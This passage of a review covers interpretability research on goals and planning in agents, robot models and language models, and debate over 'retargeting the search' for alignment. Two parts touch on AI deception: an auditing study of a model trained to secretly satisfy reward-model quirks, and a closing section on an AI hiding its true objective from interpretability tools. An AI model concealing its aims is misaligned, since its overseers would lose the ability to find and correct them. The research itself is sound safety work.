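3. **Measure.** He runs the altered agent for 1,000 episodes and compares its average cow-hunting reward with that of the original agent and the fully retrained one.

He did this for 12 rewards. Four were for hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons, and four were for gathering wood, stone, coal or iron. Two were for making torches or arrows, and two were for placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained one.

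These few weights do not necessarily contain the goal. The penalty in the first step pushed training to find a small change, and the new training mostly had to make the agent do more of what it could already do. Ten of the 12 tasks earn a reward in the normal game the first time the agent completes them, and the other two help it get around. A small change to the weights can have a large effect on how often an agent hunts cows, even if its ability to hunt them depends mostly on other weights.

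The method also requires retraining. Each new goal needed its own reward and 50 million training steps, 5% of the original training, before Bush knew which weights to copy and what values to give them.

### Overlapping and combined goals

Bush repeated the retraining five times for each reward, in different randomly generated worlds, and compared the 25,000 most-changed weights. If the five selections were random, the expected number of weights common to all of them would be

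5,000,000 × 0.005⁵ ≈ 0.00002

The real selections overlapped substantially, so the changes depend on something stable. Bush takes this as evidence that at least some of these weights correspond to the goal. But all five runs started from the same trained agent, and some weights may change easily whatever the reward is. Different goals also shared many of their most-changed weights. For example, the weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, as one would expect, since both tasks require exploration, survival and combat. So the transplants may carry some improvement in skill along with any change of goal.

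In another test, Bush copied the weights for two goals into the agent at once, averaging any weights that appeared in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both goals. This is hard to explain if the agent stores a single goal that the rest of the network uses, since writing in a second goal should have replaced the first. The result fits better with an agent that has separate tendencies for different tasks, which training can strengthen independently.

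### Reflexes or evaluations

Bush considers two explanations. The copied weights might score how well each action serves a particular goal, in which case the cow-hunting transplant would give more influence to the scoring for killing cows. Or the weights might control reflexes, so that the transplant makes the agent more likely to attack when it sees a cow. Bush calls his results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that an engineer could edit, but he leans toward reflexes and compares them to shards. He concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, and no long-range reasoning that somebody could redirect to a new goal.

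The two explanations predict much the same behaviour when a cow is in view. Their predictions would differ if the usual response no longer led to the goal. For example, an experimenter could block the normal ways of reaching coal and see whether the torch-making agent finds a detour it never needed in training. Average reward in ordinary worlds can't distinguish the two explanations, because a chain of reflexes that gathers wood, makes pickaxes and mines coal will produce torches too.

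Bush has stronger evidence that the agent's goals are separate than that it lacks long-range reasoning. He probed only for the next event of each kind, while the Sokoban researchers could read routes dozens of steps ahead. His probes could therefore have missed a plan spanning several achievements. Still, reflexes are the simpler explanation because his results don't require such a plan.

Bush found no common set of goal weights that could take any target, only sets tied to goals that were already useful in the normal game. This resembles the case where a goal is built into many goal-specific rules. Under either explanation, an engineer who wanted the agent to arrange stones in a circle would probably have no existing tendency to strengthen.

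### Making a robot arm slower or lower

Bush suggests that this limit may matter less for agents based on language models, because they may have learned about almost any goal from text. Vision-language-action models offer a partial test. Developers take a network trained on text and images, then train it on demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, made the first attempt to steer such models through their activations. In part of each transformer layer, the output is a sum of fixed vectors *w*ᵢ, each multiplied by an activation *a*ᵢ that depends on the input:

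output = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ

Each vector makes some words more probable, so the researchers could pick out vectors associated with words like "fast" or "slow". They then held those vectors' activations at a chosen value. In simulation, the "fast" vectors made the robot's gripper move 27.73% farther on average than the "slow" ones did.

Häon and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had learned to put a toy penguin in a basket. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, but the "high" vectors made little difference. In a similar test of speed, the arm always carried out the unedited model's movements, and the researchers recorded only what the edited versions would have done. These edits affect how the robot moves but don't change its goal of putting the penguin in the basket.

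Much of the later work has the same scope. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a controller that keeps adjusting the edit as the robot moves. The robot completed its task 73.88% of the time when the controller steered its height and 76.12% when it steered its speed. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) develop a mathematical theory of such steering, but they hold the instruction fixed and ask how an edit shifts a physical quantity, such as an object's position.

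*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Häon and colleagues' method on a choice between targets. The researchers told a robot to "approach the chips" when it could go to either red or yellow ones, and strengthened vectors associated with one colour. Over 10 runs per condition, this did not reliably send the robot to that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

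### Selecting a different task

Some of these models have one part that processes images and language and another that generates movements. Grant and colleagues edited both parts of π0.5 and got very different results.

They recorded activations in the movement part while the robot did one task, then inserted them while it faced a different scene and instruction. The robot's movements followed the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The effect was much weaker in some other models, such as SmolVLA (52.1%). To find out what the recording contained, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position in tests with a real arm. The unedited model reached for the object in its new place, but with the recorded activations the arm went to the old place in all 50 trials, even if that meant grasping the wrong block or empty air. The edit replays a movement rather than giving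 the robot the goal of picking up that object.

In the language part, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes where the robot could do several different tasks. They then added a single vector at the filler's positions, calculated from the average difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler. π0.5 completed the chosen task this often:

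| Condition | Successes in 150 episodes |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 |
| Filler and the task's vector | 113 |
| Filler and a random vector | 6 |
| Filler and another task's vector | 2 |
| Filler only | 12 |

This edit changes which task the robot carries out, not just how it moves. Storing the task in a replaceable form was also useful for π0.5 because it had to do different things in the same scene depending on the instruction, whereas Bush's agent always played for the same set of achievements.

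A related method can even produce combinations that the robot never practised. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, worked with π0, an earlier model in the same series. The robot had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, but it usually failed when told to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. For each known task, Li averaged the activations at the instruction's words over 20 demonstrations. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the averages for the two tasks, the edit changes the activations *h* to

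*h*′ = *h* + (1 − 2*t*)(*T*₁ − *T*₂)

where *t* rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. The edit favours the first task at the start and the second at the end. Across 20 new combinations, it raised the success rate from 9% to 83%. Much of the gain came from dividing the job in two, since simply switching from one written instruction to the other halfway through reached 69%.

However, Li also found that the robot often identified an object only by its location. He put orange juice where a wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle elsewhere on the table. When he used the activations and wording for a task with the wine bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old position and picked up the juice. In a separate test, he moved the target objects to new positions, and all four models he tried failed every time. So an edit that seems to select an object may only select a place, as in the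 maze. Grant and colleagues raise the same problem for other studies that steer a robot's choice of object, because each object usually appears in the same position during training.

The language edits could only select tasks that the robot already knew how to do, because Grant and colleagues calculated their vector from runs in which the robot followed the real instruction in the same scene. They also used the edits only when no real instruction was present, so they did not test whether an edit could override an existing goal, as correcting an agent with the wrong goal would require.

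## Do language models plan internally, and can the goal of a language-model agent be found?

Unlike game-playing networks, agents built on language models can write their plans down. Before acting, many produce a page of reasoning that anyone can read. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls this explicit planning. It calls planning implicit if the plan exists only in the network's activations, as it does in the chess and Sokoban networks.

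A language model writes one token at a time, and for most of its training it only has to predict the next token of existing texts, so it might write well without computing anything about later words. Rhyming verse is a useful test of this, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and fit the sentence. A model that picks that word early can write a line that leads up to it. Otherwise, it may reach the end of the line with no rhyming word that makes sense.

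### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network they trained to reproduce parts of the model's computation using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for a single concept.

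At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the edit changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. They could also make the model end the line with a word that didn't rhyme. After a line ending in "light", adding a feature for "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The same kind of edit had no effect at tokens other than the line break.

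The researchers replaced something more like a goal than a plan. The features encode the word that should end the line, and the model still has to find the words that lead to it. When the researchers changed the end word, the model wrote a different line to reach it, much as the robot with the stored coordinate would take a different route if the coordinate were changed. But this target lasts for only one line, and the model sets the next one itself. The target resembles the changing subgoals that Shah described, and editing it doesn't change what the model is trying to do in the poem as a whole.

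The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Maar and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic hasn't released the model. Several groups therefore looked for planning in open models.

### Information that is present but unused

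In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished whether a probe can decode the coming rhyme at the line break from whether the model uses the information stored there. They tested models of different sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

The probes tried to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. But in ordinary prose, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

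Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They took a first line ending in "fright", for example, and replaced the activations at one token with those from a version ending in "fear". If the model's second line then rhymed with "fear", the replaced activations had carried the rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines with the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
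|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information it stores at the line break. In its early layers, the model depends on the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, that dependence drops sharply and the model relies on the line break instead. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which account for about 90% of the effect of the best single-layer patch at the line break. In the other large models, probes can read the rhyme at the line break, but patching it there has almost no effect, so the probes detect information that the models don't rely on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy likewise found that probes can detect verb tense in models that don't rely on it.

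These patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The contrast is still convincing because no other model exceeded 7% at the line break. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors, using far more data, and found the same pattern in the three largest models.

### Is a changed rhyme a changed plan?

Maar and colleagues concluded more broadly that implicit planning is universal in language models, even those with 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models by adding a steering vector at a single token. The vector was 1.5 times the average difference between activations for lines with two different rhymes, such as lines rhyming with "pain" and lines rhyming with "sick". Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2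 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The two groups therefore agree about where the edits work in Gemma-3-27B and in models of the other families, but they disagree about what an edit at the last word shows. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations may just make the model process "pain" as if it were "sick". The model would then produce the new rhyme even if it chose the rhyming word just before writing it. This is the false-sighting problem from the maze experiments again, so successful steering at the last word is weak evidence of planning.

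Maar and colleagues have better evidence in the words before the rhyme. They removed the last word from second lines that a model had written and asked the same model to supply it without seeing the first line. If the earlier words had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should often supply the same rhyme again. All the models did this more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

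But a model may plan for a rhyme only in the last few words of a line. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B finished its second line with "every trick". When steered toward the sound of "pain", it was more likely to write "sun and rain". To start that phrase, the model must already be planning for "rain", but this is planning two words ahead rather than a whole line. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry most of the steering effect in four such examples, and these heads usually matter only toward the end of the line.

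### An accountant needs an "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition. Suppose a model has received *n* tokens. It plans latently if it has a representation of some word or concept *t* that does two things:

- It causes the model to write *t* at a later position *n* + *k*, with *k* > 1. They call this forward planning.
- It causes the model to write words in between that make *t* fit. They call this backward planning.

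Their simplest test needs a plan of only two words. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and the model can only choose "an" over "a" by taking the next word into account. They gave such prompts to five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All five recognised more than 80% of the cases that needed "a", but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". Such failures don't seem to come from not knowing the answer. In a similar test with simple subtraction, models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

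Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article "an". Setting these features to zero made models that had correctly chosen "an" less likely to do so. When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. The effect also became much weaker when they prevented the planned word's features from influencing other features, so the model uses "accountant" to select "an" through intermediate steps rather than simply storing the two words close together.

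The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning by their definition. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this edit, then measured how often the model, still steered toward the new rhyme, completed the line with it. The model did about equally well with both kinds of line, so the edit had not made the earlier words lead toward the new rhyme.

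The mechanism they describe explains why. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of verse become active and make the model attend back to the first line to retrieve the sound it needs for the rhyme. By then, the model has already written most of the second line. In a few couplets, the largest models did activate a feature for a particular word slightly earlier, in time to write a phrase such as "in the night".

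Hanna and Ameisen's results don't necessarily contradict those of Maar and colleagues, because the two tests made different comparisons. Maar and colleagues compared each line with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen compared edited lines with unedited ones and studied only Qwen3 models. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number of them, so their edits may have been too weak to change the earlier words in the right way. Both sets of results are compatible with models that prepare a rhyme over the last few words of a line and seldom over the whole line.

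### Small models and the wrong token

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first presented results from two small models as a replication of the finding in Claude. In one test, Gemma 2 2B had to complete a verse whose previous line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and added one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 for every token but one, where the change raised it to 0.457.

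That token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the missing word. Jacopin corrected the paper in July 2026, after further experiments showed that edits at the line break have no effect in these models. With this correction, the result shows that a word's feature can influence the output when added just before the model has to write a word, but by then the model has no line left to plan.

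Jacopin also claims that once a model settles on a word early, no later layer reverses the choice, a pattern the paper calls "prolepsis". To test this directly, Jacopin added a contradictory feature in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, at up to twice the strength of the first edit, and could not redirect the output. In Leela, by contrast, the final layers often overturn a winning move that earlier layers ranked first. The evidence for prolepsis is fairly narrow, and Jacopin concedes that the later layers of any such network may tend to preserve whatever is already strong.

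*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a much larger test on small open models, with 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 generated lines. Edits at the line break never changed the rhyme. They strongly affected the next word, which shows that they reached the network, but their influence faded before the end of the line. The simplest explanation is that these models choose a rhyme only when they write it. The paper treats this as an inference, not a finding, because the models could hold a plan in some form that the features it used don't capture.

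Size probably explains part of the difference from Claude. By that paper's estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models in the study. But Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break, while steering at that position works well in Gemma2 9B, which is about an eighth of the size. Something in how Google designed or trained the Gemma models must also matter, but nobody has identified it.

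Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why training on text produces so little planning. A model learning from existing text predicts each word from the actual words before it. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still go on to predict "accountant". A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, as the Sokoban agent does when it jams a box. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily for agents, may therefore encourage language models to plan more. These experiments don't test that idea directly, although Maar and colleagues did find more planning in models further trained to follow instructions.

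### An agent that reads a map

Unlike a rhyme, which is a target for a few seconds of writing, an agent's goal has to guide many separate actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid with walls toward a marked square. Before each move, it received the current grid as text, with one token per square, A for its position and G for the goal. It then wrote some reasoning and named a direction.

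The researchers first studied only its behaviour. They used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, from completely open to mazes without loops, and measured the share of moves that lay on a shortest path. It was 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. In mazes it was 66.6%. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent with a habit like the maze mouse's attraction to the top right would have done worse on some of these versions.

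In other grids that contained a key, a locked door sometimes blocked the way. The agent then fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it can pursue a subgoal. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The agent collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

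Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that the instructions don't fully suppress this association. That is plausible, and such an association would resemble a shard. But the instructions for these grids also explained how to use keys and doors, which may have made the key seem relevant even when there was no door.

### What the activations reveal

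The researchers next tried to decode the agent's representation of the grid. They recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began reasoning and at three tokens after it finished. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square and predicted whether the square was a wall, open, the goal or the agent.

A linear probe scored 39.1% on 11 by 11 grids, while a small neural network scored 75.7%, so the information is there but not encoded in a simple linear way. The probe found the true goal square 83 to 99% of the time, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, which blurred the decoded maps. The most probable square was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

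This shows that the network represents the rough location of the goal when it starts reasoning, but not that it represents that location *as a goal*. The prompt displays a G on the map, so researchers could decode the same information from a network that merely summarised the map.

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many of the agent's errors come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

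The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In open areas, two of the four directions are often equally good, so some of the agent's mistakes will look correct on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded maps did, which is odd if those maps show what the agent believes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their choice of a single goal square. The match does improve when they allow several candidates, but any move then has more ways to count as correct.

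### Before and after reasoning

After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the maps decoded by the probes fell from about 75% to 60%, and the goal and the agent became harder to locate. But the next move became easier to decode. A decoder trained to predict the agent's next 10 moves got the first one right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using those from after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder was more accurate with the activations from before the reasoning.

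Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the network from a broad picture of the grid and a longer plan toward the immediate action. The shift toward the next move is clear. The evidence for a longer plan is weaker, because the decoder got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guesses among four directions, but agents in a grid often keep going the same way. Suppose the agent continues straight on 65% of its steps, a made-up but reasonable figure. A decoder that finds the first move 41.5% of the time and simply repeats it would get five in a row right in

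0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7.4%

of cases. The researchers had the decoder predict all the moves at once so that its early guesses couldn't shape its later ones, but this doesn't rule out such a shortcut. The probes on the Sokoban agent reached much further ahead.

The written reasoning may also make a long internal plan unnecessary, because once the model has written out its intended route, later tokens can attend to that text. A probe on three tokens at the end would then miss most of the plan.

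### Transplanting another map

Arghal and colleagues mostly read the agent's representations, but they also tried to change its moves with activation patching. They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, chosen so that no move was right in both. Then they copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. They patched the map tokens and the tokens around the reasoning, in three layers.

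Patching one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers at once always changed it. In a control where both grids called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 cases.

Replacing the map tokens in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different map, and replacing everything just before the answer transplants a finished decision, so the successful patches don't amount to editing a goal. The failures in single layers suggest that those layers contain no single place where an edit could change only the goal. When one layer is changed, earlier layers have already passed information about the original map to other tokens.

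### Goals that arrive in a prompt

Moving the letter G or telling the model to go to the key instead is enough to send this agent somewhere else, without activation patching. Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can be given a very wide range of tasks in words, and it can often pursue tasks its developers never thought of.

This is good evidence of flexible goal pursuit, but little evidence of where the network keeps the goal. A language model can attend to its prompt at every step, so it could pursue whatever goal the prompt contains without ever forming a compact internal copy that somebody could replace.

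*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) studies this problem in the robot model OpenVLA. It treats the goal as spread over many tokens, which is consistent with the failure of narrow patches in the grid world. It defines the executed goal as the first one whose conditions hold for five steps in a row or until the episode ends, whatever the instruction was. An edit that only changes how the arm moves therefore doesn't count as a change of goal.

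*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes edits that change an agent's action at all from edits that change it to the intended one. A readout from the last few tokens of the agent's reasoning predicted how firmly it had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. A baseline that used only length reached 0.644, so much of that signal can be obtained from length alone. The paper also notes that no direction was known in advance to steer this model. This makes a failed edit hard to interpret, because the method itself may not work on the model.

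Prompts also leave some of an agent's tendencies unchanged. The grid-world agent still went for useless keys when instructed to take the shortest route. If training has given a model its own aim, a new prompt may change the model's task without removing that aim.

### An objective planted on purpose

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have such an aim so that people could practise finding it. The model learned from invented documents that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain odd preferences, and it learned to satisfy them while keeping this secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it, using interpretability as one of several methods. Other Anthropic researchers later found a feature for these preferences that was active in all 100 chat prompts they tested, but in only one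 of the same 100 texts without the chat format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. The model's habit of recommending chocolate in recipes depended much less on these features, because training had also linked recipes directly to chocolate. A planted objective is easier to investigate than one that arises by accident, because its designers can check any claim against the right answer. The training documents also describe the aim in words, which makes it likely that the network has a recognisable feature for it. An aim that emerged from ordinary training might have no such feature, and as Hanna and Ameisen note, it might never produce a single word that researchers could trace back to it.

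## Could an AI be aligned by retargeting its search?

If researchers can find an unwanted aim inside a model, they might also be able to replace it with a better one. Wentworth proposed aligning AI this way in an online post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He had noticed that people who proposed alignment schemes often said their schemes would work much better with good interpretability tools, which help researchers find out what a network is computing. He argued that with tools that good, developers could skip the schemes and set the AI's goal directly, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search".

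### Two assumptions and three steps

The strategy assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, the user's intentions, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to let people correct it). It also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search process that accepts many different goals.

The assumption about concepts comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so small uncertainties about their motion grow until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, are still useful for prediction. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all describe the gas in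 much the same way. It is much less clear that human values are natural in this sense.

If both assumptions hold, developers would take three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve the target.

For the robot that stores a coordinate, the last step only requires replacing (5, 5) with (1, 1). In a capable AI, the new value would be something like the AI's own concept of what its user intends, and the AI would use its knowledge of the world to work out what that requires.

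Wentworth expected some complications. Developers would probably have to express their target in terms of the AI's concepts instead of finding a single concept that already matches it. They would need experiments to learn which targets an AI can easily represent, and he guessed that user intention would be easier than human values. They would also have to keep retargeting the search throughout training, starting when it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned AI doesn't develop before they intervene.

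Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which means choosing an objective that would be good to achieve, and inner alignment, which means getting the AI to pursue it. A mesa-optimizer with an objective of its own is a failure of inner alignment. Wentworth claims that retargeting would eliminate the inner problem, because developers would write the objective into the AI instead of hoping that training produces it.

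Retargeting leaves outer alignment unsolved. Wentworth didn't think the basic version was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. But he recommended it as a baseline because it removes one hard part of the problem and makes the remaining parts easier to see. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, later included it among the ways interpretability could help make AI safe.

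### If the tools are only partly good enough

Shah agreed that retargeting was an interesting baseline, but he preferred the more complicated schemes. They don't require the AI to contain a retargetable search, and he doubted that it would. They can also use weak interpretability tools.

His example was debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Even if the tools could only confirm whether particular neurons are active, one debater could use them to show that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, and the judge could act on that. Retargeting gains nothing from such partial information, because developers need to identify a whole concept and a whole search process before they can connect them.

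Wentworth accepted that these were the main points of disagreement. In the original post, he had argued that if either assumption is false, many of the other schemes may fail too, because an AI with unrecognisable concepts would be hard to interpret at all. He also suggested that an AI without a general search might not be very dangerous.

The first argument doesn't really answer the debate example, where the judge only needs to recognise one alarming thought. The second depends on an unproven link between danger and general search. Leela's policy network plays chess far better than most amateurs, although nobody has found a replaceable goal in it. Wentworth could fairly respond that chess is a narrow skill, but nobody knows how capable a system could become with a large collection of such skills.

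Developers might also benefit from reading a search's target even if they couldn't edit it. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter suggested that developers could check the target during training and start again with different settings if it was wrong. The new model would develop heuristics for its new goal. This would be expensive, although developers might be able to stop each attempt as soon as a stable target appeared. Repeated attempts would also tend to select for goals that the tools used to read the target fail to detect.

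### The part that sets the subgoals

If a search serves changing subgoals, Wentworth would replace only the goal of its outermost call. Shah had considered the more drastic option of cutting the search routine out of the AI and using it as a separate problem solver. Engineers would then have to supply its heuristics by hand, unless they could also extract the part that produces them.

Wentworth's version works only if the AI's search has an outermost call that researchers can find. Researchers did not find the part of Claude that chooses the last word of each line of verse, and the Sokoban network doesn't seem to store even its choice of next target. Shah was also unsure where the AI's concepts would be stored in the design Wentworth described, and thought this might cause further problems for retargeting.

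### Editing a person

Wentworth and Shah disagreed about retargeting an adult human. Wentworth expected the edited human to be quite unlike a normal person, because they would single-mindedly pursue one target.

This argument resumed in the comments on Wentworth's 2025 plan. One critic argued that a mind's values are spread messily throughout it, so changing them to something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine having different goals and make plans for them that are not much worse than their plans for their own goals. This suggests that planning is largely separate from goals, at least over short periods. An edit that made a person permanently plan for the imagined goals would redirect much of their ability.

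The critic accepted that such an edit might eventually work for 10 minutes, but not for 50 years. If somebody edited a clever person, alone on an island with plenty of supplies, to spend much of their time on one hard problem in number theory, that person would sooner or later wonder why they were still working on it. The editor couldn't simply remove that question, because solving a hard problem requires the freedom to ask which questions are worth pursuing.

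False memories of a promised reward might keep the person working. But the memories would have to be believable, and anyone who could design a believable reward could usually offer a real one instead. After a few hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, as long as the editor would accept perhaps a tenth of the person's full effort. Making further edits over the years also seemed more promising than a single edit at the start.

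This is only a thought experiment, and an AI might have a simpler structure than a human. But the Sokoban agent behaved similarly on a small scale, usually abandoning an imposed route once the researchers stopped editing. The critic also thought aligning an AI would be harder than the island case, because the new goal would have to survive everything the AI later learned.

### Coming up with plans and judging them

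A search has to generate plans as well as judge them. Shah pointed out that a network that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't look through 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider 10 plans, or even a million, but most of its skill would then lie in generating good plans to consider. If engineers changed only the target, the network might keep generating plans that suited the old target.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the plans a network comes up with vary in how well they serve the new goal, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the network judges them perfectly and picks the best of *N*, the result is on average

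μ + *c*_N · σ

where *c*_N is about 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 4.86 for a million. Choosing among plans is therefore well worth doing. But now suppose that a network trained on the new goal comes up with plans that are on average 5σ better. A random plan from that network would usually beat the best of a million from the retargeted one.

The 5σ gap is made up, and nobody has measured the actual gap for a learned search. It could be small if Wentworth is right that heuristics depend mostly on the environment. It could also be large, as in the complete Leela program, where the policy head would keep directing an edited search toward winning moves.

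The alignment researcher Mark Xu, who gave the example of Stockfish's specialised heuristics, developed this objection in the same discussion. He argued that an AI might have a good concept of human values and still need a lot more training to predict which actions serve them. Until then, it would lose to AIs with more specialised skills. He expected specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed rather than add a little to it.

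As an illustration, Xu compared random sorting with quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. Shuffling 10 items until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs only about 24 comparisons because it exploits the structure of the problem. However, quicksort is also retargetable, since it can sort by size, age or any other consistent rule. The example shows that a good algorithm can be much faster than blind search, but not that it has to be tied to one goal.

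Wentworth largely accepted that most tasks favour specialised systems, but replied that those systems would not be generally intelligent and that general ones would pose most of the extreme risk. Another participant expected retargeted AIs to serve human values inefficiently but well enough, because developers with such good tools could retarget every AI that mattered. Xu answered that efficiency matters even under moderate competition. He compared the efficiency gap to the one between an older machine-learning method and modern training by gradient descent. On this view, the strategy's success depends partly on whether developers can agree to use it.

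Xu also argued that a capable AI would do much of its work by building specialised tools, as people do. Powerful tools are easy to train to achieve measurable goals, but much harder to train to serve human values. A correctly retargeted AI would therefore face its own alignment problem with the tools it builds. This is a serious difficulty, but an AI aligned by any other method would face it too.

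### An AI that hides its goals

Retargeting might also fail if a deceptive AI made its real objective hard to find, or led developers to edit something that has little influence on its behaviour. One proposed answer is to run the interpretability tools continuously from the start of training, so that developers can examine an objective before the AI can hide it. This fits Wentworth's advice to retarget during training, but it would probably be very expensive.

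The tools would also have to recognise a search that is only half formed, and developers might not have much time to find it. In the Sokoban network, the mechanism for choosing between routes appeared about 1% of the way through training. That network had no way to deceive anyone, but the result suggests that developers would need to start looking very early.

### A concept too vague to aim at

Even if developers find the right concept and connect it to the search, the concept may be too vague to guide a much more capable AI. This difficulty is known as the pointer resolution problem.

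An eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask whether animals have souls. He probably cares about something closer to whether animals can suffer, or whether their welfare matters, but he has no clear concept of either. If someone permanently set his goal to "protect whatever has a soul", his later behaviour would depend on how he reinterpreted "soul" as he learned more.

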